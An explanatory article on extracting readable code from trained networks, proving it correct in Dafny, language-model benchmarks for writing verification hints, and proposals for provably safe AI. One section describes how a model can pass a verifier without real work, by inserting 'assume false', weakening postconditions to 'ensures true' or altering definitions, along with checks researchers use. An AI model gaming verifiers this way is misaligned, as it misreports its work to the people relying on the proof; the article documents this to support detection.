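Programs that perform many steps usually have short code because they repeat the same operation over many inputs. MIPS gets its one loop from a fixed template and can't discover another, while deep distilling finds loops in the network itself. In *Deep Distilling*, Blazek, Venkatesh and Lin (2021) train a type of network called an essence neural network and condense its weights into code. According to Lin, in *Distilling generalizable rules from data using Essence Neural Networks*, these networks learn without gradient optimization, the usual step-by-step adjustment of weights.

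The conversion groups neurons with related patterns of connections, testing for one type of pattern after another. For each group, it then picks a for-loop that runs over the neurons and translates their shared pattern into the body of the loop. For example, two lines of Python could replace 100 neurons that each compare one pixel with its right-hand neighbour. Blazek and colleagues describe the code as equivalent to the network but generally orders of magnitude more compact. The code can also contain nested conditions and useful intermediate variables.

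One test used cellular automata, in which a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, the new value of a cell depends on the cell and its two neighbours. There are eight possible patterns of three cells, and a rule gives a result for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. UT Southwestern's *UTSW team’s new AI method may lead to ‘automated scientists’* (2024) reports that deep distilling saw examples from only 16 rule sets and produced one algorithm that was accurate for all 256. This sounds more surprising than it is. If the rule is a number from 0 to 255, its eight binary digits are the eight results, so one line covers every rule:

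```
new = (rule >> (4*left + 2*centre + right)) & 1
```

The line picks out one digit of the rule. For rule 110, which is 01101110 in binary, the cells 1, 0, 1 select the digit at position 5 (counting from 0 on the right), which is 1. A network that has found this structure should handle the other 240 rules the same way, but finding it from 16 examples is still a success.

In another test, the network learned to tell vertical from horizontal shapes using a few images of perfect lines. The resulting code also worked on dotted lines, zigzags and patterns with several lines. Blazek and colleagues also tried the method on MAXSAT, the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that as many logical conditions as possible hold. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best answer, so the distilled code can only be a good rule of thumb. They report that on such problems their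 rules resembled human-designed algorithms and did as well or better.

Code that matches its network exactly can still only be as good as what the network learned. The method also works only for essence neural networks, so it can't explain an already trained RNN. Its published tests focus more on images, grids and logical problems than on sequences, and they provide little evidence about memory that builds up over many steps.

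### A transformer made of pointers and small formulas

Michaud and colleagues wrote that their techniques could apply to architectures other than RNNs. An RNN passes a hidden state from step to step, but in a transformer, the most widely used architecture, each position in the sequence has its own list of numbers, and attention heads copy information between positions. Transformers often store more features than the list has numbers by representing them as overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Lookup tables and formula searches are hard to use if every number mixes several variables.

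Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, avoid the problem with a new architecture, the Discrete Transformer. It differs from an ordinary transformer in three ways:

- Every value has its own place. A layer appends its results to the list, whereas an ordinary transformer adds them to the numbers already there.
- An attention head fetches one number from one position and doesn't change it.
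- All arithmetic happens in tiny networks, each of which normally reads only two numbers from the list and produces one.

The network has to learn which two numbers to read and which position to fetch from. These are discrete choices, so Zhang and colleagues start with soft choices, which spread weight across the options, and make them discrete during training by lowering a number called the temperature. For example, the softmax, the usual function for turning scores into shares, gives three options with scores 2, 1 and 0 about 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the first option gets 99.995%, so the network in effect picks it. Their function also involves random sampling, which this example omits. They found that a network performs its task accurately before all its choices have become discrete.

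Extraction then treats the two kinds of parts separately. For attention heads, it tests two hypotheses on recorded data, that the head always looks a fixed number of positions back, or that it picks the smallest or largest value within a window. For the tiny networks, it runs PySR, a symbolic regression program that uses a genetic algorithm. It then starts from the output, drops terms with small weights, and replaces every remaining value with its pointer or formula until only the inputs are left. For the parity of the last two bits, which Zhang and colleagues use as their example, the result could look like this:

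```
p = x[i-1]             # attention head: one position back
y = abs(x[i] - p)      # tiny network: XOR as arithmetic
```

Some heads match neither hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues report that on their benchmark these heads were noise or duplicates and didn't affect the final programs.

They describe their success rate as comparable to that of MIPS on the discrete tasks that both methods can attempt. Their method also works on tasks whose intermediate steps contain decimals, which MIPS can't label, and it has an advantage on some of the tasks that MIPS failed. For example, a single attention head could compute the smallest number so far, using a window that reaches back to the start of the list.

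Running totals are harder because each head fetches one number, so a network with a fixed number of layers and heads can add up only a fixed number of inputs. Heads that look 1, 2, 4 and 8 positions back, in four successive layers, could total up to 16 numbers, but a 17th would need another layer. An RNN can keep a running total of any length in one hidden number. The architecture therefore determines which programs can be extracted, and Zhang and colleagues show that changing its constraints leads to different but equivalent programs for the same task. An extracted program shows how this restricted network solves the task, which may not be how an ordinary transformer would.

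### Programs for single attention heads

Many ordinary transformers already exist, and replacing them with a restricted architecture would require retraining. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), a language model writes programs that approximate a transformer's attention heads. For each position in the text, a head assigns weights to the positions it can attend to, and the program has to predict those weights from the text. The program for a simple head might return "the previous word", which is the fixed-offset pattern of the Discrete Transformer. A language model can also propose rules that no one listed in advance, such as "the nearest opening quotation mark". Like MIPS, this approach doesn't change how the network is trained. But the programs predict only attention weights, so even a perfect set of them would leave out the arithmetic in the rest of the network.

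### The methods side by side

The column on exactness separates two questions where it can: whether the output matches the network, and whether it is correct for the task.

| Method | When the network becomes discrete | Output | Tasks | Exactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPS | after training | Python program with one loop | short lists of bits or whole numbers | correct on all test examples for 32 of 62 tasks; may differ from the network elsewhere |
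| Quantized bottlenecks | after training, with optional retraining | finite-state machine, plus a network that encodes images | Atari games, small languages, counting modes | usually the smallest correct machine where one is known; lower scores in two of six games |
| Minimum description length | during a genetic search | very small network that a person can rewrite as code | counting, brackets, binary addition | hand proofs for six of eight tasks, on inputs of any length |
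| Deep distilling | special network from the start | Python code with loops | images, cellular automata, MAXSAT | code equivalent to the network, according to its developers; a rule of thumb on MAXSAT |
| Discrete Transformer | during training, as the temperature falls | Python formulas | short lists, including decimals | closely approximates the network; success comparable to MIPS on shared tasks |
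| Programs for attention heads | never | one program per head | attention in ordinary transformers | approximate |

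## Proving the extracted program correct

Formal verification can show that a program is correct on every allowed input, while testing covers only the inputs someone tried. Someone writes a precise statement of what the code must do, and a computer checks a proof that the code does it. Of the 32 programs that MIPS extracted, Michaud and colleagues published such a proof only for the binary adder. They used Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks the code and its proof together.

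### How Dafny checks a program

This small Dafny method adds the first n odd numbers, which should give n²:

```
method SumOfOdds(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * n
{
  total := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant total == k * k
    invariant k <= n
  {
    total := total + 2 * k + 1;
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, a fact about the input that the method may rely on. The `ensures` line is a postcondition, a fact about the result that the method must guarantee. Together they form the method's specification. The `invariant` lines are loop invariants, which must be true when the program reaches the loop and after every pass through it.

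Dafny's verifier doesn't run the loop. It checks four facts about it:

| Check | In this example |
|---|---|
| The invariants hold before the first pass | k and total are both 0, and 0 = 0² |
| If they hold before a pass, they hold after it | total becomes k² + 2k + 1, which is (k + 1)² |
| When the loop ends, they imply the postcondition | k has reached n, so total = n² |
| The loop does end | n − k shrinks by 1 on every pass |

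The top two rows are a proof by induction. They cover every n, although the verifier only ever considers a single pass.

Dafny turns each check into a logical formula and hands it to an SMT solver, an automatic prover that searches for values that would make the check fail. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the check passes. Otherwise Dafny reports the line it couldn't prove, and for some failures it can also give a concrete counterexample, as Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) explain in *AxDafny*.

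A failed check doesn't always mean the program is wrong. If you delete `invariant total == k * k`, Dafny rejects the method even though it still computes n², because the invariants are the only facts about `total` that the verifier can use after the loop. Much of the work in verification is finding the right invariants. Programmers also add `assert` lines, which make Dafny prove an intermediate fact that a later step needs. Both kinds of line are hints for the prover and don't change what the program computes.

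### The proof for the adder

Michaud and colleagues rewrote the extracted adder in Dafny and added a specification and hints. This is the core of it in simplified notation:

```
requires  s and t hold 10 bits each
ensures   result == BitAddition(s, t)

b := 0;  i := 0
while i < 10
  invariant  b is the carry out of the previous column
  invariant  every digit so far is right for its column
{
  result[i] := b XOR s[i] XOR t[i]
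  b := (b + s[i] + t[i] > 1)
  i := i + 1
}
```

The Python program stores each digit in the variable `a` before outputting it. The Dafny version writes the digit directly into the result and still uses `b` for the carry.

BitAddition defines what correct addition means. It reads each input as a 10-bit vector with the lowest digit first, adds the two vectors with Dafny's built-in addition, and splits the sum back into ten bits. It has no explicit carry, so it is a standard independent of the program. A proof against a specification that repeats the program's steps is much weaker evidence of correctness. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) reports this fault in some entries of an earlier collection of verified programs. The adder's file also has a postcondition with a formula for each digit, which is closer to a restatement of the loop.

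The invariant for the carry looks odd at first. Let p and q be the two input bits in the column just finished, and r the digit that the program wrote there. Except at the start, when the carry is 0, `b` must equal:

```
(p or q) and not (r and p != q)
```

The formula covers these cases:

| p and q | r | Carry into the column | Carry out of the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 or 1 | equal to r | 0 |
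| both 1 | 0 or 1 | equal to r | 1 |
| different | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| different | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the bits differ, the column total is 1 plus the incoming carry. A digit of 0 therefore means that a carry came in and must go on to the next column. The formula recovers the carry from the inputs and the output alone, which is probably why Michaud and colleagues chose it, since a postcondition can't refer to `b`, which exists only inside the method.

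A different invariant makes it easier to see why the loop adds correctly. After i columns, let S and T be the numbers formed by the bits of s and t read so far, and R the number formed by the digits written so far. Then:

```
R + b · 2^i = S + T
```

At the start everything is 0, so the equation holds. Suppose that it holds before some column with bits c and d. The total b + c + d is between 0 and 3. XOR makes the new digit 1 when the total is odd, and the new carry is 1 when the total is at least 2, so the total equals the digit plus twice the new carry. The left side of the equation therefore becomes R + (b + c + d) · 2^i. The right side becomes S + T + (c + d) · 2^i. Both sides have grown by (c + d) · 2^i, so the equation still holds. Here it is for 6 + 3:

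| Columns done | Digit written | Carry b | R + b · 2^i | S + T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 6 + 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 6 + 3 |

This is how a ripple-carry adder works. The invariants in the published proof establish that each digit is right for its column, but the file contains no separate argument that such digits add up to the bit-vector sum, so the solver had to prove that step itself. It could probably do so because the width is fixed at ten bits, which makes the question finite.

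### What the proof covers

Dafny proved that, for any two arrays of ten bits, the method finishes, never reads outside the arrays, and returns the lowest ten bits of the sum. Michaud and colleagues describe the result more broadly, writing that the program "correctly adds any binary numbers, not merely those in the test set". But the precondition allows only ten-bit arrays, and the method drops the carry out of the tenth column, so 1,023 + 1 gives 0.

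The dropped carry makes the result 1,024 too small whenever the sum is 1,024 or more, which happens for 523,776 of the 1,048,576 possible pairs (just under half). The training examples also drop the carry, so the program does what the task asked. If both numbers are below 512, the result is the ordinary sum.

Exhaustive testing would also show whether the program is correct, since there are only about a million pairs. An ordinary computer could run the Python program on every pair and compare the results with Python's own addition in well under a minute. This would be slightly better evidence than the proof, because it would check the Python program itself and not a translation of it.

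A proof has an advantage over exhaustive testing when inputs are long. Two 32-bit numbers have 2^64 possible pairs, which would take about 585,000 years to test at a million per second. The induction above works for any length. The published carry invariant would too, since it only involves neighbouring columns, but the file's specification would not, because it uses 10-bit vectors throughout.

*A benchmark for vericoding* by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) contains a more general specification, which requires the value of the output to equal the sum of the values of two bit strings, whatever their lengths. The MIPS adder would fail it even with a loop of the right length, because adding 1 and 1 takes two digits and the program returns one. For strings of equal length, appending the last carry to the output would be enough to meet it. The equation above then becomes the specification,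 since R + b · 2^n is the value of the n digits followed by the carry.

### From the network to the specification

The proof covers only one of the links between the trained network and what a user wants:

| Link | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network to Python program | both are right on test examples | they may differ on other inputs |
| Python program to Dafny program | a person translated it | the translation may contain a mistake |
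| Dafny program to specification | machine-checked proof | Dafny or its solver may have a bug |
| Specification to what the user wants | a person reads it | the user may expect the last carry |

The proof doesn't involve the network's weights, so it would remain valid even if the network made mistakes. The evidence about the network comes from testing. The network answered a batch of 65,536 examples without error, and its reported loss is 0. For random examples, a perfect batch of that size rules out an error rate above about 0.005% with 95% confidence, but the network could still be wrong on up to about 48 of the possible pairs. This bound is slightly optimistic because the search accepted a network as soon as it had one perfect batch.

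Running the network on all the pairs would close this gap for ten-bit inputs, but neither version of the paper reports such a test. The network's behavior on longer inputs would remain uncertain, because small numerical errors can build up over a long string.

The translation into Dafny changed some details. Python lets a program add True and False as 1 and 0, but Dafny doesn't, so the Dafny version needs a function to convert them. It also still declares the variable `a` but never uses it. These changes are harmless, and a reader can check them by eye in a program this short. For longer programs, avoiding hand translation would be safer. Breen and colleagues note that Dafny can compile verified programs to Python, so a user could run the compiled version instead of the extracted one, though they would have to trust the compiler. MIPS could also write Dafny directly, since its programs all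 follow a fixed template.

### Automating the hints

Michaud and colleagues wrote that this manual work should ideally be fully automated. The Dafny file has 113 lines and the Python program has 11, an unusually high ratio that is partly due to the conversions between data types. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) covers ten algorithms and data structures, with an average of 1.14 lines of specification and proof for every line of ordinary code and tests. It also warns that writing the hints can take a large and unpredictable amount of effort.

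Three members of the MIPS team, Chloe Loughridge, Anish Mudide and Max Tegmark, also worked on DafnyBench, which measures how well language models write these hints. Loughridge and colleagues took 782 verified Dafny programs, deleted every `invariant` and `assert` line, and asked models to restore enough of them for Dafny to accept each program. The models got up to ten attempts and saw Dafny's error messages after each failure. They could not change the specification or switch off the verifier.

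The best model in 2024, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 67.8% of the programs. But 26.9% need no hints at all, so it solved only about 56% of those that do, assuming that it handled all the easy ones. Scores have risen a lot since then:

| Year | System | Programs verified |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 67.8% |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 89.2% |
| 2025 | at least one of several models | 96.8% |
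| 2026 | AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.7% |

The 2025 results come from Bursuc and colleagues. Breen and colleagues built AxDafny, which lets a model repair its file up to 20 times and keeps notes on the lessons from earlier attempts. They report a lead of 6.5 percentage points over the best earlier result, but they compare it with a system that scored 86.2%, and its lead over Claude Opus 4.1 is only 3.5 points.

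Much of the progress seems to come from better use of error messages. The best models of 2024 solved about 54% of the programs on their first attempt, and GPT-5.5 did about the same in tests by Breen and colleagues. With repeated repair, GPT-5.5 reached 88.9%. Memorization may also explain some of the gains. Most of the benchmark's programs had been on GitHub with their hints since 2023 or earlier, so later models could have seen them in training.

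*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) classifies DafnyBench as annotation completion, which is a narrower task than writing a whole program and its proof. Annotation is the relevant task for MIPS because the program already exists. Many of the other 31 programs should be easier than the adder. In the gravity program, for example, the loop invariants would be the two equations used in the earlier hand proof, one for `a` and one for `b`, and a current model could probably find them.

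### Writing the program and the proof together

Bursuc and colleagues use the word vericoding for a harder task, in which a model receives a formal specification and has to write both the program and its proof. They published 12,504 specifications in three languages. In Lean, which mathematicians also use, the author has to guide the proof in more detail than in Dafny. Verus adds verification to the programming language Rust. They tested nine models on specifications that passed their quality checks, usually with five attempts per task:

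| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Bursuc and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Verus programs use Rust's fixed-size numbers, so a proof has to rule out overflow. Models have been trained on Lean mainly with mathematical theorems. A Lean user always sees the state of the proof, while the models were shown it only five times per task. The specifications also differ between languages, so the differences in the table don't reflect the languages alone.

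Arithmetic on bit strings was especially hard. The general specification for binary addition belongs to a group of 62 such tasks, for which the models had ten attempts instead of five. The share solved by at least one model was 48.4% in Dafny, 12.9% in Lean and 4.8% in Verus. Writing a verified adder for inputs of any length was therefore not routine for the models of 2025.

In 2026, Breen and colleagues tested AxDafny on 250 competition problems that they had translated into Dafny specifications. It verified 56.4% of them, while GPT-5.5 verified 11.6% in a single attempt. AxDafny's rate fell from 75% on easy problems to 28% on hard ones.

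Of the 127 easy and medium programs that AxDafny verified, only 38 passed the original competition tests. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, because the specifications set no limits on speed. None gave a wrong answer, because the specifications did require correct results.

### Proofs that establish too little

A model that only has to satisfy the verifier can do so without writing a useful program. The simplest trick is to add `assume false`. Anything follows from a false statement, so every later check passes. A model can also replace a postcondition with `ensures true`, or keep the postcondition but change a definition that it uses. These are the main problems and the checks that researchers use:

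| Problem | Check |
|---|---|
| The file switches off part of the verifier | search the file for `assume`, `{:verify false}` and similar commands |
| The model changed the specification | compare it with the original |
| A definition in the specification is now trivially true | have another language model review the file |
| The specification was too weak from the start | see whether it accepts outputs known to be wrong |
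| The program has no useful postcondition | look for one that uses a function from the specification |

Honest models can run into the last two problems as well. If the adder's only postcondition were that the result has ten bits, a program that always returned ten zeros would pass. Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of their successful solutions and found that, although the proofs were valid, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the task.

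Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Verified but Vacuous*. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun a published method for writing verified code on short Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the solutions, but only 5.3% of the accepted solutions had any postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that used a function or predicate from the specification. The prompt's example put the expected results in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes during verification and tests only when the program runs. For most solutions, Dafny had checked little more than that the program finishes and avoids errors such as reading outside an array.

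Vempaty and colleagues' check for a useful postcondition takes less than ten milliseconds but is crude. The adder would pass because one of its postconditions uses BitAddition. It would fail with only the digit-by-digit formula, even though that formula is meaningful. The researchers acknowledge that their check can reject good specifications written this way.

A specification can pass this check and still be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues built a system in which language models write the specification, the program and the proof, and every finished program has to pass the check. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests, though they caution that a failed test doesn't prove the specification was at fault. AxDafny's verified programs gave no wrong answers, and a separate review of its 250 specifications had led to fixes in 14 of them. This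 comparison is only suggestive because the languages and problems were different.

Success rates for the whole process, starting from a problem description, are still low. On VeriContest, a set of competition problems in Rust, Vempaty and colleagues' system succeeded in 7.8% of attempts. The best earlier result was 5.5%, for GPT-5.5. The two used different numbers of attempts and different test set-ups, so the gap may not mean much.

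For MIPS, the specification is the hardest part to automate, because its input is a set of examples and not a description. Michaud and colleagues could specify addition because they already knew what the network was supposed to compute. This would be harder for an algorithm people don't know, which is a problem for any plan to replace networks with verified code. The training examples could at least help test a proposed specification, which should accept every correct output and reject any of those outputs with one digit changed. A specification that passes could still be wrong on inputs the examples don't cover.

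## The proposal to replace learned networks with verified programs

Once Dafny had accepted the proof of the adder, the program could replace the network that had found the algorithm. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed treating powerful AI systems the same way in *Provably safe systems*, five months before the MIPS preprint appeared. Tegmark later helped supervise the MIPS project.

They fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, could cause a catastrophe, either on its own or in the hands of a malicious user. They don't think testing can rule this out. Their proposal relies on the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one, and they mention a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a large library of formal proofs. People could therefore let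 an AI they don't trust write a program together with its proof, and run the program only if a small checker accepts the proof.

### From a learned skill to proof-carrying code

George Necula proposed software of this kind, which he called proof-carrying code, in a 1998 thesis. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work of producing it into four steps:

| Step | Who does it under the proposal | Who did it for the adder |
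|---|---|---|
| Discover the algorithm | machine learning | a recurrent network, during training |
| Write the specification | people, with help from AI | people |
| Write code that should meet it | AI | MIPS in Python, then a person in Dafny |
| Prove that the code meets it | AI | people wrote the hints and Dafny checked the proof |

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro considered the last two steps the hardest. People had already written seL4, a small operating-system core with a complete set of proofs, but it took enormous effort, and the plan needs AI to do such work quickly and on a large scale. They were hopeful because finding a proof is a search, and AI had already mastered other huge searches, such as those in chess and Go. A search also becomes much smaller if it can be split. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of 40 binary symbols, but searching for each 20-symbol half separately leaves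 only about 2.1 million candidates in total. Splitting a proof this way requires knowing the statement that links the two halves, which in a program with a loop is often the loop invariant.

Their most controversial claim is that the powerful systems people deploy should generally not be neural networks. They argue that networks succeed because they are easy to train, since a small change in any weight has a measurable effect on the error, while a search through Python programs has no such guidance. After training, though, a network is only one way to organise a computation, and they expect ordinary software to do the same job just as well. This is true of the adder, whose loop needs only a few logical operations per digit. They cite the fact that networks do worse than older methods at interpolating functions of a few variables, which is weak evidence about translation or conversation.

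The proposal includes two ways to get the code. A language model could write it directly, much as a scientist turns an intuition about falling objects into an equation. But a model may need AGI-level intelligence to put all of its own know-how into code, and by then the method might come too late. Alternatively, a second AI could study the first one's weights and extract the algorithm, which is automated mechanistic interpretability.

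Finally, to enforce the plan, Tegmark and Omohundro want the chips used for powerful AI to run only programs that carry a proof of safety. They compare this to drug regulation, where a company has to show that a drug meets safety standards before selling it.

### Where MIPS fits in the plan

*Provably safe systems* ends with a list of challenge problems. One is to automate mechanistic interpretability. Another is to build a benchmark of networks trained on data from a known algorithm, such as a sorting method, so that researchers can test whether their tools recover the algorithm. MIPS attempts the first, and its 62 tasks are a rough version of the second, although they lack the verified reference programs that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted.

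In the preprint, Michaud and colleagues cite the proposal when they ask whether interpretability can be fully automated, and they call MIPS "a modest first step". They are more explicit about the goal in the journal version, where they propose turning AI models into programs that people can formally verify. They write that most people think this is unattainable for powerful AI because networks seem too messy to verify and extracting code from them seems too laborious. MIPS is their first step towards showing that automatic extraction is "not impossible".

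MIPS addresses the concern about labour for small networks. It does much less to address the messiness, because its networks were the smallest that could learn tasks with simple rules. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the insides of language models as "far too messy" for easy verification, which is why they want to replace these models.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark also uses the adder to argue for a law banning AGI without quantitative safety bounds, similar to the ban on selling drugs without them. He presents the adder as a toy example and concludes that the approach is "actually not impossible", which he says makes the ban easier to defend. He also repeats the overstatement that the proof covers numbers of any length. A ban is easier to justify if developers can comply with it, but a ten-line program is very little evidence that the makers of a general system could.

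### Guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro are also among the core authors of a broader proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call for AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which needs three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification, according to the world model. The adder's proof is a very simple case, as a comparison with their example of a self-driving car shows:

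| Component | Ten-bit adder | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| World model | none needed beyond the list of possible inputs | models of roads, weather, other vehicles and people, some of them learned from data |
| Specification | the output equals the sum of the inputs | a ranked set of driving rules |
| Verifier | Dafny | proofs or bounds on risk, plus monitors that check the model's assumptions during driving |

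The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, and the AI can remain a black box if the verifier approves each output before it takes effect.

Extracted programs therefore have only a supporting role. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a "complementary approach" of replacing networks, or important parts of them, with traditional software that people can verify. They say the code could come from AI-powered program synthesis or from interpretability tools such as MIPS.

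Another version of the proposal relies on extraction alone. Researchers would convert a network's policy (its rule for choosing actions) into readable code and prove safety directly from that code, without a separate world model. This might be easier where nobody can build a good world model. But a policy can also be much more complicated than the world it acts in, as in chess, where the rules are far simpler than any program that plays well.

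Chess is also an example of when extraction is unnecessary. To guarantee that a chess network never makes an illegal move, a programmer can write a short filter that rejects illegal moves and prove the filter correct. This doesn't require understanding how the network works. Extraction becomes useful when no filter can tell whether an individual output is acceptable, or when checking every output would take too long.

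### Skills that may have no short program

The programs MIPS extracted are all short, but many learned skills may be impossible to write as short programs. Translation, for example, depends on an enormous number of facts about words and their uses, and any program that translates well has to contain those facts in some form.

A long program may still be possible to verify. Programmers could put the facts in a large table and prove that the code searches it correctly, whatever it contains. The proof wouldn't show whether the entries are right, so the most important part of the skill would still need testing. A network's weights are also a program of a kind, since anyone can write out its multiplications in Python. But a proof requires a program that divides into parts, each with its own purpose and specification.

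Tegmark and Omohundro expect such parts to exist. They point to findings that language models share recurring circuits and can sometimes be divided into modules, and note that human programmers also build large programs from small functions that they can check separately. But ARC's researchers could only partly divide their 432-parameter network into modules, and a language model has many millions of times more parameters.

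If the verified version of a system is worse than the network, people will probably keep using the network. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software but says it is uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI and no substitute for work on AI safety. Tegmark and Omohundro would address the competition problem with chips that run only proven code, so that an unproven network has no advantage. This would require agreement among governments and chipmakers, which would be harder to get if the proven systems were much less useful.

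### Specifications that nobody can write

The specification for addition can be a single equation. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a harder case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful would avoid some of these problems, but it would require a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs from its weights.

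A program can also satisfy a measurable substitute in a way that nobody intended. If a hospital requires its scheduling program to keep the average waiting time below an hour, the program could comply by turning patients away. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the problem to be more serious for systems that are good at planning.

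Proponents mainly reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of the goal, so the difficulty of writing one is not specific to theirs. That is fair, but it doesn't make the difficulty smaller. People also train networks on examples because they can't define many tasks exactly. For example, nobody can say in terms of pixels what a cat looks like, yet a network can learn to recognize one.

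A more useful reply is to specify the behaviour of the whole system rather than of each part. Engineers may be unable to define correct object recognition, but they can define a safe distance between a car and anything around it. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two versions disagree.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with tasks that are easy to specify, such as ensuring that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Even this specification needs careful wording, because a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials.

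### Proofs about a model of the world

The adder only returns ten digits, but a program that flies a drone affects the physical world. Any proof about the drone's flight has to rely on a mathematical description of that world. If the description leaves out ice on the rotors, the drone can crash even though the proof is valid.

The problem is worst when the program's effects involve people or living things. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA-synthesis machines to require a proof of safety before they make anything. Such a proof would have to predict what a new sequence does in a human body. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says one plan that depends on human biology would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because scientists still don't know what much of human RNA does.

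*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible, partly because a revision of physics could make an old proof irrelevant. This is probably the least serious version of the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that current theories appear completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those domains. They concede that perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, because nobody can work out whether a molecule is toxic without data about human cells.

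A proof that a system is safe relies on a model of the world, and that model can include its own uncertainty, which then carries over into the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate of ε is, and that estimate has to come from observation.

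Proponents also reply that an AI capable of carrying out complicated and dangerous plans would need an accurate world model, so such a model must be possible. But the AI's model might be as unreadable as the rest of its weights. A safety proof also has to cover every plan an attacker might try, so it requires a much more complete model than an attacker does, who needs only one plan that works.

Finally, proponents argue that any method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is a good reason to build such models, but it doesn't justify calling the result a guarantee about the world. They also propose monitors that hand control to a simpler backup system when there are signs that the model is wrong, and approval for limited periods only.

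Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the chips. Tegmark and Omohundro propose adding sensors that detect tampering and erase the cryptographic keys, but they acknowledge that an attacker could trigger the sensors on purpose to disable a machine.

### Networks too large to prove anything about

Researchers could also try to prove things about a network without replacing it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer. The proof with the tightest bound checks every input and is very long. The shortest proof shows only that the network is at least 0% accurate, which is trivial. Proofs that use the network's structure fall in between,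 and the shorter ones prove weaker bounds.

Proving that a network is correct is difficult because the proof has to allow for the worst case in every interaction inside the network, including those that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose 100 irrelevant terms each shift a score by up to 0.01 in either direction. A proof has to allow for a total shift of 1, although the typical total is about 0.06 if the terms are independent and spread evenly over their range. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost never make a mistake, but the proof fails.

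Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that proof is the only safe path has the same problem. They use Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof. Because computers have finitely many states, they argue, a safety property with no proof can be violated in some way, and a capable attacker may find it. The logic is sound, but the proof may be far too long to write down. A text of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 possible forms, so nobody could write out a proof that checks them one by one. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that the system has a flaw.

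ARC considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal and proposes heuristic explanations. These assume that there is no hidden structure until someone points it out, just as most people would estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros although nobody has proved it. ARC's example is a circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs that always outputs TRUE. Its top half is a random tree of AND, OR and NOT gates, its bottom half is another tree with the same inputs, and a final OR gate joins them. ARC measures each explanation with surprise accounting, the method it later used on its ten-weight network:

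| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| the final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| also, each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, the circuit's output on each of the 256 possible inputs is like a coin toss that came up TRUE, which counts as one bit. The output comes from an OR gate, and an OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, which lowers the count to 0.415 bits per input. The complete explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always true and the output is too. For two inputs, the top half could be `a and b` and the bottom half `not a or not b`.

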